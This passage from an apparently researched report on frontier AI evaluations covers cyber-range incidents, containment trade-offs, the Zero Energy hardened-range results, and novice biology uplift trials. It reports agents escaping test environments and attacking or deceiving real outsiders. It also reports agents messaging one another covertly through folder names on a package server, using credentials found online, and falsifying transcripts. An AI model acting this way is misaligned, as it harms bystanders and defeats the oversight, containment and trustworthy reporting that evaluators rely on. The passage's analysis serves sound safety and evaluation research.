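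- Internet access was open, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened. It had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.
- The prompt did not tell agents to keep away from outsiders or to avoid deceiving people. AISI had not thought such instructions necessary for models with alignment training.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given the unrestricted internet access and disabled filters. His judgement may be partly hindsight, but AISI was already using finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so it knew of a safer arrangement.

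### Three ways onto the internet

Models have also reached the internet through simple mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet, but a set-up error had connected it. In a similar accident, during Irregular's test of OpenAI's models, the fictional target's name happened to match a real web address. OpenAI reports that a model exploited the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the simulation.

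| Incident | What the testers intended | How the agents reached outsiders | What would address it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | No open internet, only a package server | Exploited flaws in the server | Stronger isolation |
| AISI's range tests | Open internet for downloading tools | Misused the access they had | Limits on the connection, and live monitoring |
| Tests with set-up errors | No internet | Used a connection left open by mistake | Checks before each run |

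A remedy for one of these failures may do little to prevent another. A stronger sandbox would not have stopped AISI's agents, because they never tried to leave theirs. Clearer rules might have helped AISI, but they probably would not have stopped the agents at OpenAI, which joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task.

### What the evaluators changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that it could resume most of its evaluations. AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments. In August it had promised that the monitoring would be able to flag or block out-of-scope actions, and that staff would check whether each task was correctly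 specified and solvable by the intended route.

Open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. Under the policy AISI announced in August, staff must justify granting it, and the cyber ranges get fine-grained network controls designed to keep the tests realistic. These controls could allow a few download sites or most of the web, so the loss of realism depends on how AISI sets them for each test.

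Gizmodo reports that Anthropic paused external evaluations, without giving an end date, and briefly paused its own internal tests. Pausing external evaluations removes an independent check on whether the developer's tests gave models enough resources. OpenAI stopped giving frontier models internet access during training, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026). This change affects training rather than testing, but it is relevant because agents had learned to get through the package server during training runs.

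Governments have also started to publish advice. The Australian guidance *Securing AI testing environments*, from November 2026, recommends short-lived credentials and rehearsed emergency shutdowns, and warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards. AISI (2026) likewise says a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### What containment costs

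Many of these controls take away something a real attacker has. In a hypothetical example, a model would succeed in 50% of attempts with an attacker's resources, in 40% of test runs with an open connection, and in 30% of test runs without one. Disconnecting the model doubles the affordance gap from 10 percentage points to 20, although the model is as dangerous as before.

Containment probably takes little realism away from an ordinary cyber range. The company under attack is fictional, so the internet has no information about it, and the model mostly needs tools and general information that evaluators can supply in other ways. Containment takes away much more realism when the attack involves outsiders. No evaluator can let a model try something like the Binance thieves' fake job interviews on a real person. Real attackers also have stolen passwords, hijacked servers and other people's AI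 accounts because they are willing to harm bystanders. Evaluators can imitate these resources, but they can't responsibly supply the real ones.

Live monitoring reduces realism the least, because the model keeps all its resources until it tries something the test forbids. But when a monitor blocks an action, the evaluator can't see whether it would have worked. Counting that run as a failure would understate the model's ability, so the evaluator should report blocked runs separately.

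Monitors also need information that the agent can't alter. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. A monitor that reads only transcripts could miss such changes. AISI discovered its incident from network traffic, when its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a service that hides where traffic comes from.

Checking that every task has a solution removes one cause of both incidents, but it makes the target less realistic, because a real network may offer no way in. An evaluator might also want to know how a model behaves when it can't find one. A deliberately impossible task is safest in an environment with no outside connection.

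### Substitutes for a live connection

Evaluators can replace parts of the internet instead of simply removing it.

| Substitute | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Tools installed in advance | Skilled use of known software | The search for a tool that suits this particular target |
| Copies of websites | Manuals, techniques and old flaw reports | Recent pages, and services that respond to the user |
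| Simulated people | The planning and conduct of a deception | The reactions of real people |
| Filtered connection | Current information and software from approved sites | Most ways of contacting people, opening accounts or renting servers |

Installed tools are the easiest to provide, and a large package library restores some of the choice an attacker would have. OpenAI's package server was meant to provide that choice safely. A fixed copy with no outward connection would have removed the agents' main route to the internet, and a separate copy for each run would have stopped them from exchanging messages through it. The evaluator would have to keep such a library up to date.

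Copied websites go out of date, so the model won't have public descriptions of flaws that appear after the evaluator makes the copy, though an attacker will. Such descriptions can make a flaw far easier to exploit, as they did for GPT-4. But the evaluator can remove published solutions from the copy, so that the model can't inflate its score by looking them up.

Simulated people are a harder case. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated AISI's incident in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it would say the attack would harm real people. Believing that its targets were simulated therefore doesn't fully explain the attacks, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take bad behaviour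 seriously even when a model mentions a simulation.

Simulations like this can show what a model will attempt. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on simulated software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models. Simulations are less informative about misuse, where the attacker wants the model to deceive someone and the main uncertainty is whether the deception would work. If another language model plays the software maintainer, it may be much easier or harder to fool than a person. In AISI's incident, a real maintainer refused the code, but one refusal is far too little to calibrate a simulation. Volunteers who had agreed to receive deceptive messages would react more like real targets, though they would probably be more suspicious than usual.

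A filtered connection keeps the test most realistic, but it is difficult to build because software that appears to be read-only often allows writing. OpenAI's agents left messages for one another in folder names on the package server, using only the permissions they needed to install software. In May, other agents whose web access went through a centrally controlled cache created a Hugging Face repository with credentials they found online. Evaluators should therefore have someone attack the filter before they trust it with a capable model. AISI's SandboxEscapeBench benchmark also tests whether agents can break out of their containers.

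### Measuring what a control removes

AISI is well placed to measure how its new controls affect success rates, because it already has results from tests with open internet access. It could leave out the July runs with faulty prompts and repeat the others under the new restrictions, with the same models, ranges and token budgets. The difference would be an estimate of how much the open connection had contributed, obtained without exposing outsiders to another open test.

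The estimate might be too low for later models, which may make better use of the internet. But even a rough figure would help readers compare results from before and after October. Without one, if a new model does worse on a range than an older model did in July, readers can't tell whether the new model is less capable or just had less access.

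## Whether generous testing overstates the risk from realistic attackers

Tests of leading models usually give them things that most would-be attackers lack, even when internet access is limited. Critics of generous testing therefore worry that it overstates the risk from realistic attackers, which would be the opposite of the mistake developers make when they infer that a model is safe because it failed a test.

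Some argue that a model's high score in a maximal-affordance test exaggerates the harm likely to follow, because real attackers have a lower chance of success than the test suggests. Most attackers have less money and expertise than the evaluators, and they have to get past safeguards that the evaluators switched off. The test's target may be easier than a real one because nobody is guarding it. Making a biological weapon also requires laboratory work that a computer-based test leaves out.

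### Ability, use and harm

Two researchers at the technology company Cisco go further in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025). They argue that even a perfectly realistic test of ability would not measure risk, because risk also depends on how often attackers use an ability and how much damage they do with it. In simplified form:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

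A maximal test puts a rough ceiling on the chance that an attack succeeds, but it doesn't measure how likely attackers are to adopt the tool or how much harm they would do with it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect attackers to adopt an AI tool if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many victims at once, takes little skill or helps them evade defences. The harm depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and how many new attackers it brings in.

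Phishing, the sending of fraudulent emails, is a case where capability tests may have overstated the risk. Studies had shown that language models write persuasive phishing emails, but the FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. An industry group recorded a sudden drop that March, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web domains. Criminals were probably not limited by their ability to write the emails. Fluency may even have been the wrong thing to test, since one theory holds that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply.

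Counts of reported phishing are a crude measure and can't show whether each email became more effective. The example also predates many documented attacks in which spies and criminals used AI models, so low adoption is much less reassuring than it was in early 2025. But a test score still doesn't measure how many people will attempt an attack.

A related objection concerns marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people could already do. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues asked how much risk open-weight models add to that from existing technology such as web search, and concluded that research at the time was too thin to say. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring the addition directly. They would compare people working alone with ordinary tools, the model working alone, and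 people working with the model. Their main measure is a ratio:

uplift ratio = performance with AI / performance without AI

The ratio of the two success rates can mislead, because a rise from 0.02% to 0.1% and a rise from 10% to 50% both give a ratio of five. Anyone estimating harm also needs the rates themselves.

### Networks with nobody on watch

Leaving defenders out of a test doesn't count towards the affordance gap, but it can inflate a score as much as giving the model an extra tool. AISI said its spring 2026 ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools.

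The risk of getting caught builds up over a long attack, just as the risk of a mistake does. Suppose a model always succeeds on an unguarded range, and the attack takes 50 actions that a security team might notice. If each action has a 2% chance of ending the attack, the model would succeed 36% of the time on a guarded network. If each has a 5% chance, it would succeed only 8% of the time.

Unguarded ranges also leave out evasion, which models are relatively bad at. In Irregular's short tests, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% both at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It averaged 52% at evasion, compared with 51% for the older model. A range that doesn't count alarms could therefore show a large improvement between two models that are about equally easy to catch.

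However, defenders have to respond before the attacker finishes. In the figures Zhang used to set time limits for hackers, victims discovered only about 42% of break-ins within a week. An AI agent might be easier to detect than the people behind those break-ins, but if it needs only a day to finish, many organisations would notice too late.

### The Zero Energy result

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a range it had designed to be much harder. The range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It took five months to build, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier AISI ranges, it had no deliberate route to the goal. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists protections including encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators and software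 that watches each machine for attacks. The models started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and had to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The 12 successes imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range is at least about 74%. The models devised experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

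GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy. The Decoder reported that in AISI's July tests, the same model had nearly completed "The Last Ones", the older range with weak defences. Critics of easy targets were therefore right about GPT-5.6 Sol, because its high score on a weak network was a poor guide to its performance on a stronger one. The same criticism isn't a reason to dismiss the results of the two Astra models.

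Zero Energy still differed from a real company's network in several ways. Zorz lists AISI's caveats, and the right-hand column gives their likely effect.

| Condition in the test | Effect compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| No security team and no human or AI response to the intrusion | Easier |
| A set of Windows protections, including one for login secrets, switched off for technical reasons | Easier |
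| No software updates from September 2026 or later | Easier than a fully updated network, though many real ones are also behind |
| A router error that let models reach protected services without first taking over the outer machines | Easier than AISI intended, though real networks contain errors too |
| No real users and no clutter of old systems | Probably harder, because both give attackers openings |
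| No cloud services | Unclear |
| No human guiding the model | Harder than for an attacker with expert help |

The missing security team is the most important of these. The range's automated protection could block an action but could not investigate it, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run lasted 15.4 hours, long enough for an attentive security team to step in. Zero Energy is therefore strong evidence that the Astra models can defeat good static defences, but weak evidence about how they would fare against a company with security staff on duty around the clock. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into "fully hardened targets", so "hardened" evidently covers targets of widely varying difficulty.

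### Who could repeat it

In a case like this, critics can no longer argue that realistic attackers couldn't afford the model usage. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168 in model usage, and its fastest cost about $50. The safety case template by Goemans and colleagues gives its weakest attacker up to $1,000, enough for five runs at the median cost. Costs also fall as software improves. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the institute's best scaffold needed about 13% as many tokens as an unoptimised one to solve a quarter of a set of hacking tasks.

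Expertise also matters less than it did. The Astra models needed no human guidance beyond an objective. An attacker would still have to get a connection to the victim's network and know what to do with the control they gained. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a person, and the RAND trial of less skilled participants ended in January 2026, before either Astra model came out.

AISI had disabled the safeguards for Zero Energy. By late 2025, it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, but some took much more work than others. An expert needed ten minutes to get one model to answer forbidden biology questions, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. Once an expert had succeeded, the answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. A score from a test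 without safeguards may therefore be fairly realistic for a skilled and patient attacker but greatly overstate what an amateur could do with the same hosted model.

The amateur's disadvantage may be temporary, because open-weight models have recently caught up with closed ones on AISI's hacking tests within four to seven months. Critics can reply that companies will use those months to improve their defences, perhaps with the same models. Testing a model cannot show whether companies will do so in time.

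### Writing a protocol and doing the work

In biology, the physical work is a more lasting obstacle. Two studies of novices appear to contradict each other, but they measured different things.

AISI asked non-experts to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a feasible protocol than those with only the internet. The confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 7.9, so the benefit was almost certainly real. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds is less than 4.7 times the chance. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the result would imply a 54% success rate in the AI group, rising to 82% if half the internet group had succeeded.

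In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the physical work. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks. The tasks modelled the production of a virus, using a harmless virus as a proxy. Nobody gave the participants a protocol or told them which materials to choose. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

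Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group's chance of success was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut the chance of success by about three-quarters, multiplied it by about 2.6, or had any effect in between.

The two results probably differ, despite that wide interval. If AI had multiplied the odds of finishing the laboratory work by 4.7, about 25% of the AI group would have finished, or 19 people rather than the four who did, which is well outside the trial's interval. But at 2.8 times the odds, the bottom of AISI's range, about 16% would have finished, which the trial can't rule out.

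The trial could also have missed a smaller benefit. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but far fewer did, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. An earlier, smaller study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), recommends choosing a procedure that almost nobody in the control group can complete, so that AI has room to help. Hong and colleagues' procedure met this condition, but it was nearly as hard for people with AI.

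Partial progress gives some support for a modest benefit. The AI group did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, though the steps are not independent, since people who fail early can't reach the later ones. 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

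Vaccaro and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand how large an effect would be worrying, such as a fivefold increase, and then checking whether the results exclude it. The laboratory trial's interval excludes a fivefold increase, so by that standard the trial is more informative than "no significant difference" suggests. It is much less reassuring for someone who would worry about a doubling.

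Poor use of the models may explain part of the result. The models gave participants workable instructions for growing cells, but for another task they often gave the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Forty percent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. People who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, but AISI reports that in its own laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Neither comparison shows cause and effect, because participants chose how much to use the models.

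The trial was generous in some ways and restrictive in others. It supplied an equipped laboratory, materials, unlimited attempts and models without safety filters. A lone novice would have to arrange all of this, so even a 5% completion rate may overstate that person's chances. But participants could not ask another human for help or study the tasks outside the sessions, and they had only eight weeks. They also used models that are now more than a year old, and GPT-5 became available only in August 2025, in the later part of the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

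Results in computer-based biology look more like those of AISI's protocol study. Zhang and colleagues found a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy among novices (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On one virology task, they gave the novices the most important published paper but made the models search for it, which probably reduced the measured gain. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reviews this research and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

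The gap between plans and laboratory work is good evidence that written tests exaggerate what novices can do. It is much weaker evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* predicts that scientists from neighbouring fields will use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, and that specialists will gain mostly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. Both groups may be able to supply most of what a test of planning or design leaves out.

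### Ten thousand amateurs and ten experts

The same score can be badly wrong for one group of attackers and nearly right for another, so it matters which group does more harm. As an example with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 weak attackers and ten strong ones each use a model once.

| | 10,000 weak attackers | 10 strong attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success without the model | 0.02% | 30% |
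| Chance of success with the model | 0.1% | 40% |
| Expected successes with the model | 10 | 4 |
| Successes that the model adds | 8 | 1 |
| Uplift ratio | 5 | 1.3 |

If the model succeeds in 60% of runs in a maximal test, someone who applied that rate to every attacker would predict about 6,000 successes instead of 14. Nearly all of the error comes from the weak group. For the strong group alone, the prediction would be six successes instead of four.

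The weak group has more successes, but the strong group does more total harm if each of its successes is more than 2.5 times as harmful as one of the weak group's. That could easily happen if the weak attackers deface websites while the strong ones shut down hospitals. Marginal risk counts only the harm the model adds, and the strong attackers would have had three of their four successes without the model. By that measure, the strong group accounts for more harm only if each of its successes is more than eight times as harmful.

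If each weak success causes $1 million of harm and each strong one causes $50 million, the model adds $8 million of harm through the amateurs and $50 million through the experts. A developer who tested only typical users would miss most of the added harm, and looking only at the experts' uplift ratio of 1.3 might lead a developer to dismiss them too quickly.

Attackers can move between these groups. If a leaked toolkit or an unfiltered open-weight model gave 1% of the weak attackers the same chance of success as the strong ones, those 100 people would succeed about 40 times, far more than everyone else combined. The number of attempts may also rise as attacks get cheaper.

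### The price of a false alarm

Defenders of maximal testing can accept nearly all of this, because they would rather overestimate the most an attacker could do than underestimate it. Vaccaro and colleagues take a similar view of uplift studies, arguing that missing a model that enables a catastrophe is worse than raising a false alarm.

A high score is weaker evidence of danger when more harmless models also get one. Suppose, as in the earlier example of failed tests, that 300 of 1,000 models would be dangerous if a real attacker used them, and that all 300 score high on a generous test. If 350 of the 700 harmless models also score high, a high-scoring model has a 46% chance of being dangerous. If only 70 do, the chance is 81%. If the test is so easy or so generous that every model scores high, the chance stays at the original 30%.

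Even a 46% chance of danger may justify caution. If releasing a dangerous model does 20 times as much harm as needlessly holding back a harmless one, holding back does less expected harm whenever the chance of danger is above about 5%. The factor of 20 is invented, and the real one is hard to estimate because false alarms can also reduce safety. A model that can break into a hardened network can help the network's owner find the same weaknesses, so restricting it may leave some defenders worse off. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to limit that harm by giving their strongest hacking models to selected defenders first.

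The strength of evidence needed also depends on the response. Zorz reports that after Zero Energy, the NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. This advice is sensible even if very few criminals could repeat the result today, because better monitoring and faster updates also protect against human attackers. Keeping a model from the public for months is much more burdensome, so a developer considering it has good reason to find out first whether the model still succeeds with its safeguards on and someone watching the network.
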